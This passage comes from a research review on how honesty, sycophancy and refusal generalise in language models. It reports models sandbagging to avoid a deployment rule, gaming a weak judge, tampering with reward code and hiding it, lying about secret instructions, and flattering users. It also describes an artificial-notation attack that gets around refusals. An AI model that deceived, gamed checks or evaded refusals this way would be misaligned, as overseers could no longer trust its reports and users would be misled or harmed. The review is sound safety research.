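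The censored models could also classify their own answers as true or false nearly as well as an uncensored model could. A probe trained on unrelated true and false statements was about as accurate. Training had changed what these models asserted about Tiananmen Square much more than their ability to recognise falsehoods about it.

A better score after honesty training can be misleading. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, applied self-report fine-tuning to models that had been trained to follow a secret instruction. They found that the fine-tuning may erase the secret behaviour. An evaluator who still expects the model to lie about that behaviour can then mistake the absence of a lie for successful honesty training. Researchers need to check that the behaviour is still there before they interpret what the model admits about it.

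In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) tested the reverse, whether training a model on falsehoods makes it lie more generally. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer the gender of 400 blog authors, and it reasoned to the wrong answer 29% of the time. They then trained one copy on its wrong conclusions and another on its correct ones. On the censorship questions from Casademunt and colleagues, the two copies deflected and repeated government positions equally often.

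The model may not have known these conclusions were wrong, so Africa and Pfau collected 34 persuasive but false answers from a setting where a probe could recover the author's true gender from the model's activations 74% of the time. Training on these answers made the model repeat government positions somewhat more, but did not affect how often it lied on MASK. The result is tentative with only 34 examples, but it suggests that training a model to say false things, even when they contradict information in its activations, does not easily make it deceptive in general.

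### Confessions as a separate output

Self-report fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions about itself. OpenAI instead trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate "confession" after its answer. The confession lists what the answer was supposed to do, assesses whether it did, and names anything the model was unsure about. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a task and admits it can be rewarded for both the answer and the confession.

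A model might still learn to deceive whatever judges its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honest confessions will usually earn more reward. Suppose a real solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick that games them has a 50% chance. The trick earns more reward on the task. But once the model has used the trick, it can easily describe it, and the judge can easily check the description. Even if a false report would fool the judge half of the time, an honest one earns more if it convinces the judge more often than that.

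OpenAI tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write letters whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to label its sentences with the required numbers regardless of their actual length. As training went on, the judge's verdicts on the letters became less accurate, but the model's confessions, scored by the same judge, became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. This supports the argument for a case where the failure is obvious once pointed out. A subtle error in a legal opinion would be harder to demonstrate to a weak judge.

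On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and did not confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the confession rate depends on how often it misbehaved. If it misbehaved in half of the cases, it confessed to about 91% of its failures, but if it misbehaved in 10%, it confessed to 56%. According to OpenAI, most of the missed confessions came from confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions, rather than from an attempt to mislead.

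Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later, improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little. When it had behaved badly, the trained model more often stated that it had failed a requirement, while the untrained model tended to say it was unsure. Results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. In most of the new misses, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out the most important part of the confession, which was that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying a high-scoring model.

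These tests encouraged the model to misbehave in its answers but gave it little reason to hide this in its confessions. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more thorough reporting rather than a greater willingness to confess. Li and colleagues' experiment provides stronger evidence for transfer because the untrained model lied in the interrogation itself.

OpenAI presents confessions as a way to find bad behaviour and does not expect them to prevent it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes separating reporting from behaviour further, by putting the honest reporter into an adapter that is switched off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore cannot change how the main model behaves, which also means it cannot make the main model's answers more honest.

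### One truth direction or several

If a single internal signal of truth controlled all these behaviours, they would have a shared cause. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in Llama 3.3 70B. They built four sets of true and false statements, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic and fictional worlds, and a fifth set of right and wrong actions. A probe trained on any one set also worked well on the other four.

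Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect these lies, the researchers asked the model a science question in neutral terms, then asked it again with a message from a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They kept the cases where the model abandoned its original answer for the user's.

The probes also failed when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements broke the instruction and false ones followed it. A probe trained on this set scored 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, so it tended to label true statements as false. The signal it learned depended on what the user expected as well as on the facts.

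Yet a probe trained on all the sets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models' truth directions range from ones that cover everything tested to ones that cover a single kind of truth. A probe trained on one kind of truth picks up a mixture of these directions, which may not work on other kinds.

To predict when a probe would transfer, they compared directions with a version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to dimensions in which the activations vary more:

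$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the directions of two probes, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. For example, the probes $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But if the activations have 100 times as much variance in the first dimension as in the second, the weighted similarity is 0.83, because the second dimension hardly affects how either probe ranks real statements.

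The weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and ordinary cosine similarity for 56%. The close fit is partly expected, because the weighted measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and probes that give similar scores will perform similarly. Still, the result shows that ordinary cosine similarity can miss shared structure. Several studies of refusal use it to compare directions between languages or kinds of request, so a low value in those studies is weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

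Post-training seems to have made models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar change. This might help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do, but nobody has shown that the change in representation causes the flattery.

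The general direction also failed to make the model more honest. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 8B while it chose between correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07, which change the odds by only about 5% and 7%. The researchers suggest that the general direction mixes facts with sycophancy, and the sycophancy direction alone lowered the log-odds even more. A direction can therefore detect every kind of falsehood tested without controlling what the model says, as Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of probing and steering would predict. For refusal, by contrast, one direction both detected the behaviour and switched much of it on and off.

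### Lie detectors and unfamiliar lies

A detector trained on some kinds of lie should recognise others if models represent lying as one thing. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. The lies included denying known facts in a role, feigning inability, inventing a reason for a choice, and agreeing with a mistaken user. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether they had lied, training them on half of the types of lie and testing them on the rest.

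On the types of lie they were trained on, the detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model, and more varied training data did not help. The detectors had learned shallow mappings for particular kinds of lie, and transfer depended on surface resemblance. A detector trained on models that falsely claimed they could not handle text drawings also caught models that deliberately played chess badly, but one trained on factual lies did not recognise lies told in role-play.

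Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations, and under two of them the examples may not have been lies. A model that changes its answer when a user disagrees may be reacting to a cue without intending to mislead. A model playing a company spokesman may take on the spokesman's beliefs. A model may also have no access to the cause of its own answer, in which case a false explanation is a guess about itself. The labels were uncertain too, and about 25% changed when GPT-5 checked them with full information.

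Larger models did much better without any training. Qwen3 235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Models of every size detected lies more accurately when asked about another AI than when asked about themselves. Much of this ability therefore probably comes from reading the conversation and noticing contradictions, which requires no special knowledge of the model's own beliefs.

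Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026, *Did you lie?*) examined whether models trained to lie believe their statements are false. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The researchers surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models hold such beliefs. Smith and Chughtai (2025) note that the problems in testing activation-based lie detectors also affect the simpler method of asking a model whether it just lied.

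Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed what they believed. One believed that every user was a woman. It used feminine word forms when translating a sentence about going to a bakery into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers tested three detectors that use activations or the probabilities of the model's answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. The detectors' median score was 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt had told a model to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models, where 0.50 is chance.

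A fourth detector, a model that read the written reasoning, still scored 0.82, but the researchers had favoured this method by selecting models whose reasoning revealed their lies. The other three may have detected prompted lies partly by picking up signs of the instruction to lie. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on prompted lies when the model under test was more capable, but the problem with lies learned in training remains.

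### Which parts of honesty behave like a disposition

Owning up seems most like a disposition. In GPT-4.1 it carried over from school questions to long tasks with secret objectives when the training matched the model's beliefs, even where those beliefs were wrong. A response tied to the wording of the training questions would not depend on what the model believed. But the disposition is incomplete, since it weakened when the questions were about harm and has worked most clearly for secrets that the model could read in its prompt.

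Not lying under pressure looks shallower. Many models stated a fact correctly when asked plainly, then denied it when given a role that called for denial. General honesty training made censored models more truthful about politics, so this behaviour can generalise too, but the models still stated many falsehoods. Honest advice was fairly stable when prompts were reworded, but giving it did not conflict with anything the model had been told to protect.

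No experiment has yet found an internal cause that these behaviours share. A good test would start with a model that has a hidden goal from earlier training, train it to admit small errors, and confirm that the goal survived. Researchers would then measure whether the model admits the goal and whether it still lies to users while pursuing it. If one internal change made the model both more likely to admit the goal and less likely to lie, that would be much stronger evidence of general honesty than a high score on either measure.

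## Sycophancy: several behaviours under one name

Sycophancy can be a form of lying, as when a model drops an answer it knows to be correct because the user disagrees, but it can also involve no false statement. Suppose a man asks a model about his plan to open a café. He insists that a 5% profit on sales of £200,000 is £20,000, and the model gives up its correct figure of £10,000. It calls the plan superb, although the plan leaves out rent. When he mentions that he hasn't told his wife he is spending their savings, it says it is understandable to want to spare her the worry. All three replies please him, but they may have different causes, and training against one behaviour may leave the others in place.

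### What different tests count as sycophancy

Most research on sycophancy concerns agreement with the user. Researchers ask a model a factual question, push back when it answers correctly, and count how often it changes its answer. In another common test, they tell the model a user's views, ask about politics or another subject with no agreed answer, and count how often the model echoes the user.

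Praise is harder to score because whether it is excessive depends on the work being praised. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) therefore considers the quality of the user's contribution and the ability expected of that user. It reports sycophantic praise rates of 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash on moral reasoning tasks.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied how models protect a user's self-image. It compared 11 models' answers to 3,027 requests for advice with answers written by people. None of the models was newer than GPT-5. The models validated the user's feelings in 72% of their answers, compared with 22% of the human answers. They avoided giving direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88%, compared with 60%.

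Some users need comfort more than instructions, so a gap like this does not prove that the models were wrong. Cheng and colleagues therefore took 1,591 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had sided with the person posting, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other side. The models judged the two versions separately, deciding in each case whether the narrator was in the wrong. On average, they found neither narrator in the wrong in 48% of the pairs. The rates ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B.

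Some of this may be leniency towards whoever a story favours rather than deference to the user. When the researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of pairs (down from 40%), and Llama 3.3 70B in 68% (up from 67%).

A model's score on one kind of sycophancy does not reliably predict its score on another. Gemini was the least sycophantic model in these tests and GPT-4o was among the most, but in an earlier test of whether models changed their answers, Gemini was more sycophantic than GPT-4o.

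### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate internal causes of agreement and praise. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts that a model got right when asked neutrally. A user then made a false claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5, or a true one, such as that it is 6. The model's reply agreed or disagreed, with or without a compliment such as "You are brilliant". The researchers used average activations to compute separate directions for agreeing with false claims, agreeing with true claims and giving praise.

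In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered in later layers. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Steering towards false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the layers, and changed the most affected other behaviour by only 1.0. The behaviours separated less cleanly in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

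These results support separate causes for agreement and praise, but the experiment did not cover everything in the café example. The researchers inserted compliments whether or not the user deserved them, so the praise direction shows how a model produces flattery, not how it comes to overrate poor work. They did not test validation of a user's self-image. False and true agreement also differ in whether the claim is true, so the direction for false agreement could partly represent falsehood. It is unlikely to represent only falsehood, because ordinary truth probes barely detected sycophantic lies in the work by Ying and colleagues.

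Even agreement may have more than one cause, depending on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in on a fact with adopting a user's opinion after first staying neutral. In Gemma 3 12B, the internal directions for the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and a probe trained on facts worked nearly as well on opinions (AUROC 0.91) as on facts (0.98). In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity was −0.11, and the same kind of probe fell from 0.91 on facts to 0.61 on opinions. Steering also separated the two behaviours in Llama, where the opinion direction changed how often the model adopted opinions by 59 points and the factual direction by only 19.

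### How neutral preference data can teach a model to give in

A developer can make a model more sycophantic without showing it any sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied this in OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose training data is public. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer with 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

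The DPO data contained almost nothing that resembled the test. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user made a factual correction in just 11. None of those corrections led to a sycophantic answer. The preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones did. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time.

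The cause seems to lie in which models wrote the answers. In about half of the data, Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred answer and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. On the same test, the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, so it may also have taught OLMo the larger model's tendency to give in. Blank and colleagues tested this by training students on answers from 15 pairs of teacher models. They compared each student's sycophancy with

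$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ is the sycophancy rate of the teacher that wrote the preferred answers and $s_R$ that of the teacher that wrote the rejected ones. For the original pair this is ln 22.5, or about 3.1, and exchanging the teachers makes it −3.1. The measure accounted for 76% of the variation between students. With the original pair, the student gave in 35% of the time. With the labels reversed, it gave in only 0.6% of the time, far less than before DPO.

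Six other training methods that contrast good and bad answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not help, so the signal appears to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

It is less clear whether the teachers passed on sycophancy itself. Larger teachers were usually both more capable and more sycophantic, so the ratio also reflects the gap in ability. Learning to write like the stronger of two models might make a student more responsive to users in general, including users who are wrong. The students all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers used only one kind of test.

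### How much preference training adds

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy is already present before preference training. They tested three families of open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The table shows their results for OLMo 3 7B, the model that Blank and colleagues had studied.

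| Test | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Echoes the user's opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

DPO made models give up correct answers more often, by 3 points in Yang and colleagues' study and 20 in Blank and colleagues'. The tests differed a great deal. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to invented arguments and citations, and the model already gave in to these most of the time before DPO. Blank and colleagues used brief objections like "Are you sure?", which left more room for an increase. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) gives another reason such results conflict. How often a model changes its answer depends on both how strongly the user's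 claim moves it and how firmly it held the answer, and later training mostly changes how firmly it holds the answer.

The table also shows that training on human preferences doesn't fully explain sycophancy. The tendency to protect a user's self-image grew most during supervised fine-tuning. The tendency to echo a user's opinions grew most after DPO, during a later stage that rewards answers a program can check. Human preferences may still contribute, since Cheng and colleagues found slightly more emotional validation in preferred answers than in rejected ones (for requests for advice, 38% compared with 33%).

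### Warmth and correct arithmetic

Training a model to sound friendly can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had the assistant's replies in real conversations rewritten in a warmer tone, with instructions to keep the content. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models on these replies, then asked questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion.

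The first gap appeared even when there was no belief to agree with, so only about 4 of the 11 points look like added sycophancy. Still, the tone of the training data seems to have caused both effects. When three of the models were fine-tuned on the same conversations in a cold style, they kept roughly their original accuracy or improved. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so the training had not weakened every trained behaviour.

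In a smaller experiment, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others proposed one and asked the model to confirm it. The proposed answers were always correct, so the training examples never showed the model disagreeing with the user. The model got better at the arithmetic but began to confirm wrong answers that it could otherwise identify as wrong. The same happened with other kinds of mathematics and, to a lesser extent, with capital cities and medical advice.

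The rule "confirm whatever the user proposes" would have fitted all of those examples. It requires no knowledge of mathematics or geography, so it applies wherever a user suggests an answer. A shallow mapping can therefore affect many subjects if the surface feature that triggers it is common enough.

The researchers tried to prevent the spread by adding examples in which the model rejected wrong claims about capital cities. Corrections like these helped mainly on closely related subjects, and only corrections about common divisors prevented sycophancy about common divisors. But the results varied widely between runs, so this is weak evidence about how well corrections generalise.

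### Corrections on unfamiliar topics

An early method for correcting sycophancy generalised more broadly. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models, now long superseded, on claims with a clear answer, such as whether "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. Each prompt came from an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with the claim regardless of whether it was true, so the professor's opinion did not help the model find the answer. The researchers removed claims that the model could not judge on its own, because it might have learned to answer at random on those.

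The trained models echoed users' opinions 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions with no correct answer, although the training had included no such questions. The larger models also stopped agreeing with absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, although this training had included no mathematics. But the smallest model began to agree with every false sum. The tests kept much of the training format, in which users introduce themselves, state a view and offer two choices, so they are better evidence that the effect carries over to new subjects than to new situations.

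Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, obtained much larger changes from 400 prompts. They told a model to be sycophantic, recorded its answers, then trained it to make those answers less likely when the instruction was absent. Half the prompts were about language technology and half about politics. The table shows how often the models then chose the user's preferred answer, including on philosophy, which was not in the training prompts.

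| Topic | Chance | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after | Qwen 2.5 7B before | Qwen 2.5 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language technology | 50.0% | 98.6% | 50.4% | 96.2% | 72.8% |
| Politics | 50.0% | 77.7% | 53.4% | 79.5% | 76.0% |
| Philosophy (not in training) | 36.5% | 94.8% | 43.2% | 97.1% | 83.7% |

In Llama, the correction transferred almost fully to philosophy, which was not in the training data. In Qwen, it was weaker everywhere, and it had less effect on politics, which was in the training data, than on philosophy. Both models scored as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply started to guess. DPO, which Ling and colleagues ran for comparison, left Llama's score on philosophy at 94.7%.

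Ling and colleagues' training could have failed in much the same way as shallow refusal training. Sycophantic answers often begin with a phrase like "You are absolutely right!", and a model can make the whole answer unlikely just by avoiding that opening. Ling and colleagues therefore gave the first 15 tokens less weight. This helped somewhat in Qwen, lowering the philosophy score from 87.9% to 83.7%, but made almost no difference in Llama.

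*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) likewise trained on some sets of questions and tested on another, with users suggesting wrong answers.

### Languages, long conversations and other kinds of sycophancy

Little evidence exists on how well corrections for sycophancy work outside English. Shah and Singh (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six models in 38 languages and found much more sycophancy in languages with little training data, on both harmless and dangerous topics. As with refusal, some of that increase could be due to the models understanding those languages poorly. The study measured existing models, so it does not show what a targeted correction would do in those languages.

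Corrections for sycophancy have also been tested mostly on single messages, while real users can keep arguing. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that three models were more sycophantic after several rounds of a user's opinion than after one, so a model that has learned to resist a single wrong suggestion may still give in when the user persists.

Cheng and colleagues provide the best test of whether correcting one kind of sycophancy also reduces others. They used DPO to train Llama 3 8B against one kind at a time, using people's answers to judge when validation or directness was appropriate. On requests for advice, the original model validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did. After training against validation, it did so 12 points less often than people. The same training cut the gap in indirect answers from 73 points above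 people to 36, but hardly changed how often the model accepted the user's framing. Training directly against accepting the framing did not reduce it either.

The spillover from validation to directness might suggest a shared cause, but it could also come from the training pairs. Answers that open with sympathy may also tend to be vague, in which case DPO would have trained against both features at once. Correcting framing seems to require more than a change of tone, because a model has to notice what the café owner left out before it can challenge his account of why he hasn't told his wife.

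Cheng and colleagues tested versions of Llama that other researchers had adjusted to be more truthful, and found that the adjustments only partly reduced sycophancy. The 8-billion-parameter version validated users almost as much as before. In the 70-billion-parameter version, excess validation fell from 56 points to 18, but the model accepted users' framing about as often as it had before the adjustment.

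### From flattery to tampering

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) asked in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* whether a model that learns to please will go on to behave worse. They trained an Anthropic model on a series of tasks that it could exploit for reward. The early tasks rewarded it for echoing a user's political views, and a later one for altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then tested it on a task it had not been trained on, where it had access to the code that calculated its reward.

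After the full series, the model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those, it also made other code changes that hid the tampering. A version without this training never tampered in 100,000 trials. When the researchers retrained the model not to exploit the early tasks, tampering became rarer but did not disappear.

The experiment showed that a model can extend learned cheating to a new and more serious form, though very rarely. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because altering a checklist is much closer to tampering with a reward than flattering a user is. Removing the flattery afterwards might not remove what the model learned from the other tasks.

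### Whether pleasing spreads further than correcting

In several of these experiments, sycophancy seems to spread more easily than its correction. Training on neutral preference data, a friendly tone or correct sums made models more sycophantic in settings absent from the training, while training against sycophancy about capital cities or against validation often didn't carry over to other subjects and other kinds of sycophancy. A plausible reason is that a model can please users by following a simple rule, such as confirming what they say. To disagree only when users are wrong, it has to identify their errors, which takes different knowledge in medicine than in geography.

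The evidence for the asymmetry is thin, though. The arithmetic experiment used one very small model and far fewer corrections than ordinary training examples. The studies of preference data and warmth used larger models, but they measured different behaviours from most correction studies, so the effects are hard to compare. Corrections generalised well to new subjects in the larger Flan-PaLM models and in Llama 3 8B.

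The closest thing to a matched comparison suggests the opposite. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels on their neutral data, the same prompts and answers that had raised sycophancy from 12% to 35% lowered it to 0.6%. Resistance to pushback therefore spread from unrelated examples just as sycophancy had. But the low score might not mean better judgement, because a model that ignored every objection would also score near zero on a test where the user is always wrong.

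I suspect the breadth of the effect depends more on whether a simple rule fits the training examples than on whether they push towards or away from sycophancy. The users in the arithmetic data were always right, so a model could learn to agree with everyone. Corrections in which users are always wrong could likewise teach a model to contradict everyone.

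## Studies that test several behaviours together

Refusal, sycophancy and the other behaviours are hard to rank by depth when each result comes from a different team, model and test. A few recent studies instead measure or train several behaviours in the same model. When text changes form but keeps its meaning, refusal weakens more than resistance to sycophancy, though in one model most of the difference arises because sycophancy was already common. Reducing sycophancy does little to improve refusal of plain requests, but may help a model keep refusing when a user applies pressure.

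### Three behaviours under one change of notation

GPT-4.1 mini's high rate of harmful answers in an artificial notation came from a larger set of experiments on eight models. Li and colleagues produced the notation with a fixed, reversible rule, so it keeps all the information in a text but looks like no natural language. The models learned it either through fine-tuning or from examples in the prompt, and the researchers then tested ability and alignment in both forms. Ideally, neither would change. If $g(x)$ is the model's answer to a prompt $x$, put back into ordinary text where necessary, and $T$ rewrites the prompt in the notation, the ideal is

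$$U(g(T(x))) \approx U(g(x)) \quad \text{and} \quad A(g(T(x))) \approx A(g(x))$$

where $U$ measures performance on ordinary tasks and $A$, as before, measures failures of alignment. A model that cannot read the notation violates the first condition. A model whose refusals depend on familiar wording can satisfy the first and violate the second, a pattern that Li and colleagues call alignment–utility asymmetry.

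Google's Gemini 3 Flash came close to satisfying the first condition. In the notation it lost 7.3 points on a test of general knowledge, 2.0 on mathematics and nothing on science questions. But both it and GPT-4.1 mini failed more often on all three alignment tests. The first test used harmful requests. The second counted how often the model chose the answer that matched the user's stated view when the reference answer was different. The third counted stereotyped answers to questions that the text gave no means of answering, such as which of two people had done better at school.

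| Model | Failure | Plain English | Notation | Rise in points | Share of remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Harmful answer | 2.3% | 43.0% | 40.7 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Sycophantic answer | 52.0% | 68.7% | 16.7 | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Stereotyped answer | 2.0% | 15.7% | 13.7 | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Harmful answer | 13.3% | 74.3% | 61.0 | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Sycophantic answer | 56.0% | 70.3% | 14.3 | 32.5% |
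| GPT-4.1 mini | Stereotyped answer | 7.3% | 28.7% | 21.4 | 23.1% |

### Percentage points or remaining room

Li and colleagues compare the behaviours in percentage points. I calculated the last column from their averages by dividing each rise by the largest possible rise, as Ivanova did for compliance in Bashkir.

Gemini gave harmful answers to 2.3% of requests in plain English, so this rate could rise by at most 97.7 points. It rose by 40.7 points, or 41.7% of the possible increase. The sycophancy rate started at 52.0%, so it could rise by at most 48.0 points. It rose by 16.7 points, or 34.8% of the possible increase. Refusal deteriorated 2.4 times as much as resistance to sycophancy in points, but 1.2 times as much as a share of the possible increase. Using shares instead of points reduces the gap between the two behaviours from 24.0 to 6.9 points. For GPT-4.1 mini the gap shrinks less,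 from 46.7 to 37.9 points.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight behaviours before and after fine-tuning. They also adjusted for the room each behaviour had left to change, because the behaviours started from very different rates. They found that models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, so an average over several behaviours can hide the differences between them.

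The choice of adjustment also affects the comparison. On a scale of odds (the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing), the notation multiplied Gemini's odds of a harmful answer by about 32, of a stereotyped answer by 9 and of a sycophantic answer by 2, which again puts refusal far ahead and sycophancy last. I prefer the share of remaining room because it comes closest to measuring depth, as the share of cases a model handled well in familiar text but failed in the notation. Refusal is the most affected behaviour on all three scales, but the size of its lead over sycophancy depends heavily on the scale.

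### Whether refusal really comes out worst

The examples used to teach these two models the notation may have biased the comparison. About a tenth of them paired harmful requests with harmful answers, which showed the models how to comply with such requests in the notation. None showed flattery or reliance on stereotypes. When Gemini learned from harmless examples alone, its rate of harmful answers rose only from 1% to 11%, about a tenth of the possible increase. Li and colleagues measured sycophancy only with the harmful examples included. If sycophancy rises just as much without them, Gemini's resistance to sycophancy is more fragile than its refusal, and the ranking reverses.

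The effect of the harmful examples also differs between models. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 12% of requests in the notation when some of its examples were harmful, but to 28% when all of them were harmless. Perhaps the harmful examples made it more likely to recognise the later requests as harmful.

Llama 3 8B provides a cleaner test of refusal alone. After fine-tuning on harmless examples only, it gave harmful answers to 1.7% of requests in plain English and 40.3% in the notation. It scored almost the same in both forms on general knowledge (42.3% in English and 41.7% in the notation) and mathematics (67.0% and 64.3%). When harmful examples made up a fifth of the training data, the rate of harmful answers in the notation reached 79.7%, about twice the rate after training on harmless examples only.

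The samples are too small to show whether refusal and sycophancy differ in Gemini. Each test used 100 items, and the small spread Li and colleagues report between repeated runs does not include the uncertainty from the choice of items. If each rate comes from 100 independent questions, the 95% interval for Gemini's rise in sycophancy runs from about 3 to 30 points, far wider than the 6.9-point difference in the adjusted comparison. For refusal, the researchers extended three tests to 300 prompts and got similar results, but the added prompts were rewordings of the first 100.

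Some failures could also come from lost ability. To check this for refusal, Li and colleagues paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one, such as a request for an article on protecting endangered species instead of trafficking them. When the requests were written in the notation, four models' success on the harmless ones fell by only 0.7 to 4.4 points, while harmful answers rose by 51 to 64 points, so misreading cannot explain most of the loss of refusal. The tests of the other two behaviours have no such control. The stereotyping questions offer two people and "undetermined" as answers, so a model that guessed at random would give the stereotyped answer about a third of the time. Gemini would have had to guess on about 44% of the questions to produce its whole increase in stereotyped answers. That is unlikely given its scores on ordinary tasks, but guessing could account for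 part of the increase.

The size of the effect on refusal also depends on the test. In three-turn conversations, Llama 3 8B, trained on harmless examples, failed 12.7% of the time in plain English and 15.3% in the notation, a much smaller gap than with single requests.

### Why refusal did not follow ability into the notation

Llama usually did not refuse the harmful requests, even when it gave no harmful answer. In one run with harmless training, it complied with 41% of them, refused 10% and gave unclear answers to the other 49%. But when Li and colleagues made it restate each request in plain English before answering, its harmful answers fell from 40.3% to 14.3%. The model could evidently recover the request, and its refusal worked much better after it had written the request out in familiar words.

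Adding refusal examples in plain English to the training data left the rate in the notation at 38.3%, but adding the same examples written in the notation cut it to 8.3%, with little change in ability. This is strong evidence of a shallow mapping in this model, because the requests, the refusals and the amount of training were the same, and only the form differed.

The researchers also trained a probe on Llama's activations for plain English prompts. In the middle layers, it separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.99. On the same prompts in the notation, it reached about 0.80 in those layers and did no better than chance in the early ones. So the model still represented harm, but less clearly, much as several models do in languages with little training data. Replacing some activations with those from the plain English version of the same harmful request cut harmful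 answers from 52% to 2%. This shows that the model could still refuse while working in the notation, but not that a clearer harm signal restored refusal, because the transplanted activations may also have carried a decision to refuse.

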